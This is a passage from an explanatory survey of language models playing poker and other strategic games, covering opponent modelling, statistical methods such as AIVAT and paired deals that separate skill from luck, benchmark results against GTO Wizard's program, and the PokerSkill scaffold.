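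Disclosing the strategy raised the average margin by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87, Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.90 and Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.45, but only GPT-5.4's gain is statistically significant by itself. On five games the researchers could compute the exact best and worst responses to each program, which they scored as 1 and 0:

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
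|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not played |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not played |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The better models could work out a nearly perfect reply once they knew the opponent's strategy. In the hidden condition they lacked that information, and one deal reveals very little of it. Llama's scores suggest a different problem, since it did no better on these games when it could read the opponent's full strategy.

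The same researchers also tested whether models that reason more about their opponents win more. An LLM judge read 9,778 moves and scored the reasoning from 0 (ignores the opponent) to 3 (considers what the opponent expects). In games where the best action depends heavily on the opponent, higher scores were not associated with higher margins. In games that reward using one's own cards well, each extra point for reasoning about those cards was associated with 1.15 more chips than in other games. Four judges from three model families gave the same pattern. These are correlations, and they don't show that opponent modeling is useless. The matches were single deals against an unnamed opponent, with no memory of earlier play, so a model could only guess what a typical opponent does.

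### Predicting an opponent and adapting to one

In a repeated game, a model can learn from its opponent's past moves. The simplest test is rock-paper-scissors against a player who always makes the same move. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had open models play 100 rounds against such a player and separately asked them to predict its next move. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of moves correctly. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret (the points it lost compared with always playing the best reply) would have been about 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, almost the same as choosing at random, because it kept playing all three moves about equally often. Mixtral 8x7B did better, at 0.54, and a simple program that learned by trial and error which move scored best had a regret of 0.08. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory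 of mind and the ability to respond well to them *functional* theory of mind. The equilibrium strategy, which chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, also fails the functional test here because it doesn't exploit the opponent's fixed move.

Akata and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-4, using a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose one of two activities. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. GPT-4 played with a program that alternated between the two options. It kept choosing its own favorite, which earns 50 points over ten rounds, while alternating in step with the program would earn 85. Yet when the researchers asked for predictions, GPT-4 predicted the program's moves correctly from round 5 onward. When they asked it to predict the program's move before choosing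 its own, it began to alternate, also from round 5. The same prompt increased coordination with human partners. GPT-4 is an old model, and current reasoning models deliberate before every move, so this failure may be gone.

Their other result comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. Two players who cooperate get 8 points each and two who defect get 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. It is unclear whether GPT-4 failed to notice that the partner had changed, because it also defected throughout when told in advance what the partner would do. Constant defection is the best response to this partner, who never retaliates, since defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points instead of 8.

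Predicting the opponent's next move may also not be enough to play well. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, a model that predicts every move correctly and picks the best reply to it will always defect. With the same payoffs, it earns 10 + 9 × 5 = 55 points in ten rounds, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 82. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues more generally that to sustain cooperation in a repeated game, an agent has to infer the opponent's whole strategy and consider how its own move will affect later rounds.

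*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested whether models recognize a tit-for-tat opponent, using a probe that estimates from a model's reasoning which opponent it has identified. The matches split into those where the model identified tit-for-tat and those where it didn't. When it didn't, its probability of defecting rose above one half, which lowers its score because tit-for-tat retaliates. Identification mattered less when defection was the best response, as it is against an opponent that always cooperates, because the model tended to defect when unsure. A good score against such an opponent is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified it.

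More recent models seem to track simple opponents fairly well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted small programs to the choices of people and models playing repeatedly against bots. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and the programs that best described their play kept a more detailed record of the opponent's patterns than the programs that best described people's play. None of the fitted programs accounted for an opponent who was also tracking the player. Both people and models had limited success against bots that adapted.

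### Notes about opponents at the poker table

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of hold'em per session. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could save notes on their opponents between hands. The notes progressed from labels such as "aggressive player" to conditional predictions, and sometimes to remarks about what an opponent must be thinking. One agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", then bluffed with a nine and a six until Doyle folded.

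Lin and Hou report that agents with memory reached levels 3 to 5 on a six-level scale of opponent modeling, while agents without memory stayed at 0. However, the scale rates the content of the agents' notes, so agents forbidden to write notes could hardly score above 0. The finding that agents model their opponents unprompted is also doubtful, because some of the agents were instructed to track opponents.

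The evidence that the notes were correct is weak. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against actual play, and 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. More emphatic labels did tend to describe more unusual opponents. Agents changed their play about twice as much after writing a label as agents without memory did at an arbitrary point, but the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26). The agents with memory also departed more often from a standard chart of starting hands. Lin and Hou concede that the chart is too cautious for three players, so these departures could be improvements or mistakes.

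The design also cannot show whether taking notes wins money, because either all three agents at a table had memory or none did, and one agent's winnings are another's losses. The gap between the richest and poorest player was wider with memory, but not significantly, and a wide gap can come from one agent playing badly. Seating agents with and without notes at the same table would be a more direct test. *Poker Arena*, a hold'em tournament for seven models, also includes a controlled test of memory.

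### Practicing against an imagined opponent

Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, has each player repeatedly choose the best response to the average of the other's past play. If one side in rock-paper-scissors has mostly played rock, the other plays paper, the first side shifts toward scissors, and over many rounds the averages approach the equilibrium. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to strategies written in ordinary language. A model writes a plan for each side, summarizes each side's past plans, and then writes each side a new plan as the best response to the other's summary. After four rounds, it merges each side's plans into a final one. At each step, the model only has to respond to the summary of the opponent's plans, without reasoning about what the opponent thinks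 it is thinking.

They tested the plans in 13 games and negotiations, including Kuhn poker, with the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, carrying out every plan. They measured the average payoff against the other methods' plans, and also robustness, which is the worst result against an attacker who rewrites its own plan over ten rounds to beat a fixed target:

| How the model makes its plan | Tournament score | Robustness |
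|---|---|---|
| Writes it once | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Reasons explicitly about the opponent | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 |

The last two methods have nearly equal tournament scores, and a difference appears only when the opponent adapts. An adaptive opponent can find mistakes in how often a method chooses each action, which a fixed equilibrium player would miss.

The method had the best tournament score in Kuhn poker, but explicit reasoning about the opponent was marginally more robust (0.328, against 0.324 for the method). It trailed in board games without hidden information, such as Connect Four. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a version that responded only to the opponent's latest plan did far better because it quickly settled on always defecting.

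This kind of fictitious play happens before the match. The model practices against its own counterplans, which makes its plan hard to exploit. The plan then stays the same against every opponent, so the method prepares the model for opponents who adapt without teaching it to adapt to them. The robustness scores also depend partly on luck, because each attack lasts only four matches and the score is the lowest of ten results.

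## How is skill separated from luck?

A player who gets better cards usually wins more, so the result of a card game reflects luck as well as skill. Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck, but soon becomes expensive with language models. Researchers therefore also deal the same cards to both sides, or estimate how much of a result came from luck and subtract it. They have to decide what to count before using any of these methods.

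### What to count

The most direct score is the average payoff, which poker researchers usually report in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). Some papers use thousandths of a big blind per hand, and 10 of these equal 1 bb/100. Provost and colleagues say that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100.

Poker players call this number a win rate, but "win rate" can also mean the share of hands a player wins. Someone who wins 1 chip in each of three hands and loses 4 chips in a fourth wins 75% of the hands but loses an average of a quarter of a chip per hand. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played each other. DeepSeek Chat won 63.9% of its hands, the highest share, but finished last with a loss of 318 bb/100. It seldom folded to a raise, so it won many small pots and lost the large ones. GPT-5.2 won 54.3% of its hands and came first. Each pair played only 1,000 hands, so the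 order of the models is uncertain, but the example shows that the two scores can differ widely.

Researchers can also score single decisions if they have a solution to the game. One way is to count how often the model picks the solver's action, but this counts small and large mistakes equally. In Kuhn poker against an equilibrium opponent, a first player who opens by betting a queen loses 1/6 of a chip on average compared with checking. A first player who checks a king and then folds to a bet gives up 3 chips, because only a jack would have bet and calling would have won 2 instead of losing 1. A score that accepts only the solver's most common action also penalizes harmless choices, such as bluffing with a jack when bluffing and checking earn the same.

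Luck matters much less when players are scored by regret per decision, which measures how much worse each choice is than the best one available. A good decision gets full marks even when it loses the hand. Shadarevian and colleagues scored 66,306 decisions this way and found that GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99.1% of the time. But the method needs a solved game, and the researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games in their set.

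### Turning results into ratings

A tournament produces a result for each pair of models, and a rating reduces these to one number per model. Shadarevian and colleagues fit the equation

*y* = *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ + error,

where *y* is the chips that model *i* gains in a match minus the chips that model *j* gains, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the strengths of the two models, and the error covers luck and everything else. The fit finds the strengths that predict the actual margins most closely. GPT-6 Astra's strength is +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B's is −2.56, so the equation predicts a margin of 3.28 between them. Winning 3 chips from an opponent makes a margin of 6, so this means that GPT-6 Astra takes about 1.6 chips per game from Llama. The equation also allows for the schedule, so a model gets no extra credit for having met weak opponents.

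A Bradley–Terry rating has the same structure but uses only who won. The probability that *i* beats *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)), so equal strengths give 50% and a gap of 1.1 gives 75%. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted their data this way, the order of the models changed, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two lists (1 would mean the same order). They had told the models to maximize expected chips, so the list based on chips is the fairer one. A model that gives up many small pots to win a few large ones is following its instructions, but counting only wins would lower its rating.

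Elo, the chess rating, also uses only wins, losses and draws, but it updates after every match instead of fitting all the matches at once. A player with rating *R*ᵢ has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)) against one with rating *R*ⱼ. After the match, the rating changes by a constant *K* times the difference between the actual and expected scores. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) starts every player at 1500 and sets *K* to 32. A win against an equally rated player therefore adds 16 points, while a win against someone rated 400 points lower adds about 3. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the matches, which is a drawback when the models don't change.

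TrueSkill, a system from Microsoft, stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It updates both using the order in which players finish, so it can handle tables with many players. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) used it to rate 17 models at ten-player hold'em tables. In December 2025, GPT 5.2 led with 1131.8 on a scale where a new model starts at 1000, and DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking) had 1090.3. With TrueSkill's default settings, a lead of that size would put GPT 5.2 ahead of DeepSeek in only about 57% of games. Finishing order doesn't reflect the size of a win, so a model that ends one chip ahead gets as much credit as one that ends with half the table's money.

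### How many hands are enough?

The uncertainty of an average depends on the number of hands, *n*, and on the standard deviation of a single hand, *s*, which measures how widely results scatter around their average. For a score in bb/100, the 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 × 100 × *s* / √*n*.

If *s* is 10 big blinds, an interval of ±5 bb/100 takes about 154,000 hands, and halving the interval takes four times as many. Cutting *s* to a third lowers the number of hands needed for ±5 bb/100 to about 17,000, which is why researchers work so hard on removing luck from each hand. Li and colleagues estimate that 150,000 hands would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each model and setup.

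The standard deviation can be higher than the round figure of ten big blinds per hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 in a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. With that standard deviation, an interval of ±5 bb/100 takes about 259,000 hands. The paper also discusses a 2015 match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by a little over 9 bb/100. The formula gives an interval of ±9 bb/100 for that match, and the paper describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

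PokerBattle.ai, held in 2025, was much shorter. Nine language models played hold'em for five days with blinds of $10 and $20. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641. The models played 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. o3's lead of $3,050 is 152.5 big blinds, or about 4 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the 95% interval is about ±32 bb/100 for each model's result and about ±45 for the difference between two independent results. Showing that a lead of 4 bb/100 was more than luck would have taken nearly half a million hands per model.

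The event supports some weaker conclusions. o3 won 48 bb/100, so its profit was probably not all luck, although singling out the winner of nine players overstates its skill. Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000 bankroll, and the three most successful models together won $99,128. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* summarizes an analysis by the poker player Victoria Livschitz, who found that other models tried to play more hands against Llama. The final order may therefore depend partly on which models happened to be in the hands that Llama lost. Livschitz also considers 3,800 hands too few for definitive conclusions.

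Researchers who don't want to assume a standard deviation can use the bootstrap. *Poker Arena* randomly drew 50 sessions from its 50 results, allowing repeats, and added up each model's chips. It repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of each model's totals as its confidence interval. In one session, where everyone started with 1,000 chips, Claude won 3,475. Some of the random draws include that session three times and others leave it out, which widens Claude's interval. The bootstrap can't correct for luck that affected every session, or for unusual hands that never came up.

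### Dealing the same cards twice

In paired deals, two players play the same cards twice, swapping seats in between. If the first seat gets a king and the second a queen, each player holds the king once. Whoever wins more with the king comes out ahead. People would recognize the cards the second time, but a model with no memory of the first hand cannot.

Kuhn poker shows how much pairing helps. If both players follow the equilibrium with *a* = 0, so that neither is better, the variance of a hand (the square of the standard deviation) is 1.39. About 1.16 of this comes from the cards and 0.22 from the players' random decisions to bluff and call. Pairing removes all the variance from the cards, so it reduces the number of hands needed about sixfold. In hold'em it removes less, because two models often play the same cards differently. If one folds before the flop and the other calls, the shared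 cards affect only one of the two results.

Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle use this method in a poker benchmark announced in February (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). According to *Game Arena* (2026), the organizers shuffle the decks for 100 hands in advance and have the models play the series twice, with seats and cards exchanged the second time. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands. With ten models, that is 900,000 hands in total and 180,000 for each model, almost 50 times as many as at PokerBattle.ai. If the standard deviation is 13 big blinds per hand, 180,000 hands would give an interval of ±6 bb/100 even without pairing. The interval for a single pair of models would be ±18 bb/100, so the overall scores are much more reliable than the results of individual matchups.

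With ten players at a table, a full exchange of seats takes many more games. Vals AI approximated one in its first tournament, which had ten models. It fixed the shuffles with 10 random seeds and played each seed with 10 random seatings, for a total of 100 games of 100 hands each. The same seed can give a strong hand to different models in different games. In one example, several models held the same pair of aces, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. Luck could still affect the results a lot, because seats were random instead of rotating evenly and chips carried over from hand to hand. Vals AI reports that a model that came first in one seating was eliminated early in another.

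### AIVAT, step by step

AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, also removes luck that pairing leaves behind. It builds on a standard technique, the control variate, which subtracts from each result a measure of luck that averages zero. This reduces the variance of the results without changing their average. According to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, if the measure of luck has a correlation of *r* with the result, the best correction leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a correlation of about 0.95.

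AIVAT requires the odds of the cards, the complete strategy of at least one player, and a value function, which estimates how much each situation is worth. Researchers have a complete strategy when they test a model against a known program. When two language models play each other, researchers know neither strategy, so AIVAT can correct only for the luck of the cards.

For example, a model might play a hand of Kuhn poker from the first seat against a tester who plays the equilibrium strategy. The model gets a queen and checks. The tester bets with a jack, and the model calls and wins 2 chips.

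AIVAT begins with the tester's card. The model couldn't see the jack, so it would have done the same against a king. The tester always bets a king and bets a jack a third of the time, so after a bet it holds a king with probability 3/4. The average over both cards is

¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1,

and this replaces the 2 chips that the model won.

AIVAT next corrects for the tester's decision to bet. The tester had a 2/3 probability of betting and a 1/3 probability of checking. With a queen, the model's expected result is −1 after a bet and +1 after a check, which averages −1/3 at those probabilities. The bet therefore left the model 2/3 of a chip worse off by chance. AIVAT adds this back, raising the score to −1/3.

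The last correction is for the model's own card. At equilibrium, the first player expects −1 with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and 7/6 with a king, which averages −1/18. The model held the queen, which is 5/18 worse than average, so adding 5/18 back gives a corrected result of −1/18.

The score of −1/18 is exactly the expected result for a first player who makes no expected-value mistakes. The score would also have been −1/18 if the tester had held a king or had checked, or if the model had folded. If the model instead bets its queen and the tester folds a jack, the model wins a chip, but AIVAT scores the hand at −2/9. This is 1/6 lower than −1/18 because betting the queen is a mistake that loses exactly 1/6 of a chip in expected value.

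### Why the correction is unbiased

The value function was perfect in this example, which it never is in hold'em, but errors in it do not shift the average score. Suppose it wrongly valued the model's queen at −5 after a bet and +3 after a check. The average value before the tester acts would then be ⅔ × (−5) + ⅓ × 3 = −7/3. The correction would be +8/3 after a bet and −16/3 after a check. Bets happen twice as often as checks, so the corrections still cancel over many hands. They cancel for any values, provided the probabilities are right, so bad values only make the scores scatter more.

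The averaging over hidden cards is also unbiased, because the opponent can't see those cards and so acts the same way whatever they are. One practical benefit, according to Burch and colleagues, is that a player can't raise its expected score by adapting its play to the scoring method.

Their own value function for hold'em was crude, since it came from a much simplified version of the game that couldn't tell most card situations apart. AIVAT still cut the standard deviation by more than two thirds when one player's strategy was known:

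| Score | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed for ±5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| Corrected for the cards | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| Also averaged over one player's possible cards and game-ending actions | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

How much AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed depends on who is playing. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used for research, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players followed the equilibrium strategy from which its values were calculated. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, it removed 75%. This may be why estimates for the GTO Wizard test differ. Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, while Li and colleagues say the factor is about thirty.

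The proof assumes that researchers choose the value function before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm instead tuned one on the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating, which the program Pluribus had played with human professionals. All 14 players then appeared to be winning more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. With other tuned functions, they produced statistically significant evidence that each player was a winner, and equally strong evidence that each was a loser. The original analysis of Pluribus did not have this problem. Pluribus had lost chips overall in that experiment, but the AIVAT analysis showed that it had outplayed the professionals.

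Stopping a match as soon as the result looks significant can also make luck look like skill, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of hands chosen in advance. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines AIVAT with intervals that remain valid however often researchers check them, so a test can end early once one player is clearly stronger.

### Raw and corrected scores

The test against GTO Wizard's program shows how much the correction can change. Over 5,000 hands, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from an opponent that is far stronger than they are. Provost and colleagues publish each part of the correction, in bb/100:

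| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | +29.05 | +20.94 | −26.34 |
| Averaged over the opponent's possible cards | +5.52 | +5.62 | −25.98 |
| Luck from the cards | +9.59 | +7.20 | −11.36 |
| Luck from the opponent's actions | +13.77 | +18.83 | +1.42 |
| Corrected score | −17.84 | −20.35 | −16.04 |

Subtracting the two kinds of luck from the second row gives the corrected score, apart from a small discrepancy for Claude. GPT-5.3, the best model after correction, would have ranked only sixth among the language models by raw chip results. GPT-5.4's luck was worth 47 bb/100, which is a lot even for 5,000 hands, where a standard deviation of 13 big blinds gives an interval of ±36 bb/100. However, players in this test had twice as many chips as in the simulation by Burch and colleagues, so larger swings are expected.

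Corrected scores are still uncertain, and the paper reports their uncertainty in two tables that don't match. For Claude Opus 4.6, the main table gives ±8.6 and the detailed one gives 4.39. For most models, the first figure is about 1.96 times the second, as it would be if the main table showed 95% intervals and the detailed one showed standard errors. But for five of the GPT entries, including GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, the two tables give the same figure. The most likely explanation is that the main table mixes the two measures. GPT-5.3's interval would then be about ±6, not the ±3 printed beside its score.

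On that reading, GPT-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is 4.3 ± 10.5 bb/100, so the test doesn't show which is better. Two models' intervals can also overlap when the difference between them is significant. Claude Opus 4.6's interval runs from −29.0 to −11.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from −35.3 to −26.3, yet the difference is 10.5 ± 9.7, which is just significant. Computing the interval for the difference directly avoids this mistake, though with this many models a few pairs will pass such a test by chance.

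Provost and colleagues rank players in their detailed table by the lower end of each interval instead of the average score, which favors players whose scores are more certain. As a result, the program that always folds ranks above Grok 4, although Grok 4 lost slightly less on average.

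## How well do models play poker?

Most poker tests of language models use heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players, and "no-limit" means a bet can be any size up to a player's whole stack. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. The player who posts the small blind acts first before the flop and last in every later round. Acting last is an advantage because that player sees the opponent's choice before making their own. The players swap seats after every hand. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that the full game tree has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions.

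### The early record

Models could discuss poker long before they could play it well. A 2023 analysis by Akshat Gupta found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 departed from equilibrium play even before the flop, a stage people can learn to play from charts. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver asked ChatGPT to narrate a hand in an ordinary $5/$10 game, inventing the players but dealing the cards at random. He described its errors, including a bad call with an ace and a two of different suits, in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* (Silver Bulletin, 2025).

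*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested models more systematically. With the help of trained poker players, the researchers collected 11,000 solved situations from before and after the flop and asked models what to do in each. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and several Llama and Gemma models all fell short of optimal play. Extra training on solved situations helped, and models with higher scores also won more when they played each other.

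A test like this is fast because it doesn't require playing tens of thousands of hands. But a model can answer separate situations well and still play badly. Suppose a test used Kuhn poker and counted only the solver's most common action as correct. The equilibrium second player bluffs with a third of jacks and calls with a third of queens, so the "correct" answers would be to check every jack and fold every queen. A model that gave these answers would score 100% in the second seat, but it would be playing like Nit, who bets and calls only with kings. A first player who noticed could win 1/6 of a chip per hand, instead of losing 1/18 against equilibrium play, by betting every jack and folding every queen to a bet.

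In a real hand, a model's earlier choices also affect the decisions it faces later. After a strange call before the flop, it must play on from a position that a good player would rarely reach, perhaps with a large pot at stake. Provost and colleagues make a related objection, that *PokerBench* uses hand-picked situations that don't cover everything that comes up in play.

### Five thousand hands against GTO Wizard

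In the benchmark that Provost and colleagues published in March 2026, each model played 5,000 whole hands against GTO Wizard's program. The models had no calculator, solver or other tool. The program learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it computes its strategy during play instead of looking it up. The scores below are in big blinds per 100 hands, after AIVAT's correction for luck. The intervals are 1.96 times the standard errors in the paper's detailed table.

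| Player | Result (bb/100) | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 6.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 7.3 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 7.6 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 | $177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 9.6 | $123 |
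| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.4 | $59 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 13.5 | not given |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 ± 15.0 | $34 |
| *Program that always folds* | −64.6 ± 3.4 | |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 ± 17.8 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 29.9 | $3 |
| *Program that checks or calls* | −241.1 ± 26.2 | |
| *Program that acts at random* | −284.9 ± 29.6 | |
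| *Program that always goes all-in* | −380.6 ± 4.3 | |

(For GPT-4o, the paper's main table gives −64.9. The detailed table gives −60.9, which agrees with the separate parts of the luck correction.)

The program that always folds is the most useful baseline. Folding every hand would lose half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, or 75 big blinds per 100 hands. The measured loss is smaller because the opponent sometimes folds first or lets the program check. A model that loses more than this program would do better to fold every hand. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as the program, while GPT-5.3, which Provost and colleagues say came two years and nine months later, lost a quarter as much.

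Much of the improvement seems to come from letting models reason before they act. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 with reasoning switched off, which is statistically no better than folding every hand. At its highest reasoning setting, it lost 17.8. Past some point, more reasoning brings little measurable improvement on this test. GPT-5.3's extra-high setting cost more than three times as much as its high setting but scored only 2.2 better, well within the margin of error.

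Strong professionals win 5 bb/100 because their usual opponents make mistakes. GTO Wizard's program makes very few, so a professional would probably lose to it too. The benchmark includes no human players, so these scores don't measure the gap between GPT-5.3 and a professional.

Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard's program by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 lost to GTO Wizard's program at about the same rate without using poker software. Li and colleagues write that models play "catastrophically" when they receive only the game state and a generic instruction, yet four of the six such results in their table are better than Slumbot's. The comparison is indirect, since GTO Wizard has probably improved its program since 2022, and losing less to one opponent doesn't guarantee winning head to head. Slumbot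 has a public interface, so researchers could settle the question by having a model play it.

The latest published scores for models without special help are from April and May 2026, when Li and colleagues tested two newer models against the same program. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 4.9, the best result to date, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 ± 5.5. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3 is 2.8 ± 7.7, so it may not be a real improvement. In June 2026, GTO Wizard still stated on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no major model had won, though winning is a hard standard against an opponent so close to equilibrium. All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra and probably understate what current models can do.

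GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5.3, but the gap is 1.8 ± 9.4, so there may not be a real difference. Li and colleagues see the result as a paradox and suggest that deeper reasoning may raise more considerations without giving the model a way to rank them.

### What the models do wrong

Poker players sort starting hands into 169 kinds by the two ranks and whether the suits match. Provost and colleagues charted what GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 did with each kind and compared the charts with those of GTO Wizard's program. In the small blind, GPT-5.3 raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. In the big blind, it reraised only with the very best hands and called with almost all the rest.

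Suppose a player reraises only with a pair of aces, kings or queens, or with an ace and a king, which together make up 34 of the 1,326 possible two-card hands (2.6%). The aces win very little if the opponent folds to every reraise. A call also reveals that the player has none of these strong hands, so the opponent can bet heavily on later rounds with little fear of facing aces. A balanced player avoids both problems by reraising with some weaker hands and sometimes just calling with strong ones.

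The models' charts also show much less mixing than the equilibrium program's. With some hands, that program raises some of the time and calls the rest, while the models tend to take the same action every time. Provost and colleagues attribute this to how the models reason, since they seem to look for the action that earns the most with the hand they hold, without considering the range, which is the full set of hands they could hold after the same betting.

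A bluff on the river shows why the range matters. Suppose that the pot contains 100 chips and a player bets 100. The opponent can call 100 to win 200. If a fraction *b* of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns

200*b* − 100(1 − *b*),

which is zero when *b* = 1/3. A player who would bet 20 strong holdings in this position should therefore also bluff with about 10 weak ones. Someone who looks only at the cards in hand cannot work this out. Bluffing may look reasonable with each of 40 weak holdings, but a player who bluffs with all 40 is bluffing two times in three, and the opponent can profit by calling every time.

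Frequency mistakes lose nothing against GTO Wizard's program, so they can't explain the 16 bb/100 that GPT-5.3 lost. Some of the loss may come from the reraising fault, which is an expected-value mistake if the model calls with hands that it should always reraise. Misread cards account for another part of the loss. Provost and colleagues don't break the loss down by betting round or type of decision, so it isn't clear where most of it occurs.

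In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in older models' reasoning. The models played Leduc hold'em, the small research game, and limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They often relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating, and they got basic facts wrong. For example, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten of different suits too weak to play, although the hand wins about 60% of the time. Some models also acted against their own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

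Dai and colleagues measured these problems by having GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 samples of each model's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, grades for factual accuracy ranged from 0.18 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini itself. Grades for whether the models' actions matched their reasoning ranged only from 1.53 to 1.87. The smaller models therefore had more trouble getting facts about the game right than acting on their conclusions.

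### How PokerSkill works

Li and colleagues believe that models already know the principles of good poker but often apply the wrong one. A model can explain pot odds (the cost of a call relative to the pot) and bluffing when asked about each separately. During a hand, it must decide which consideration matters most, and it may also misread its cards. The researchers' scaffold, PokerSkill, hands much of this work to ordinary software and divides each decision into four steps.

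First, a state analyzer assigns the player's hand to one of 23 classes and labels the shared cards by how easily they could make straights or flushes. It also matches the betting to one of about 60 patterns. In one pattern, the player has bet the flop and the turn, and the opponent has called both times and now checks the river. The opponent would probably have raised a very strong hand by then, so a large bet may work.

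The software then gives the model only part of the advice in a skill library written by experienced poker players among the researchers. Before the flop, the model receives one of 12 tables that list how often to take each action with each hand. After the flop, it receives general principles and the entries that match the analyzer's labels. On the river, the advice also covers blockers, which are cards in a player's hand that make the opponent less likely to have a strong hand.

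The third step limits the model's actions. Each hand has an attack budget for betting and raising and a defense budget for calling. Every bet reduces both, and larger bets reduce them more. For example, a player raises before the flop with an ace and a king, and the flop is a king, a seven and a two of three different suits. The player now has a pair of kings with the best possible side card, and the library gives this hand an attack budget of 3 and a defense budget of 4. If the player bets and the bet counts as 1, the budgets fall to 2 and 3. If the turn is another seven, the pair of sevens on the table lowers each budget by another 0.5, and the advice is to check this round because the opponent may have three sevens. On the river, the remaining defense budget of 2.5 should still allow a call. If the shared cards had included four hearts and the player held none, the advice would have been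 to check and perhaps call one small bet.

In the last step, the model chooses among the remaining actions and sets the size of any bet within the given limits. If its reply is invalid, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of hands, the software substitutes the most cautious allowed action.

All three models that Li and colleagues tested lost less with the scaffold:

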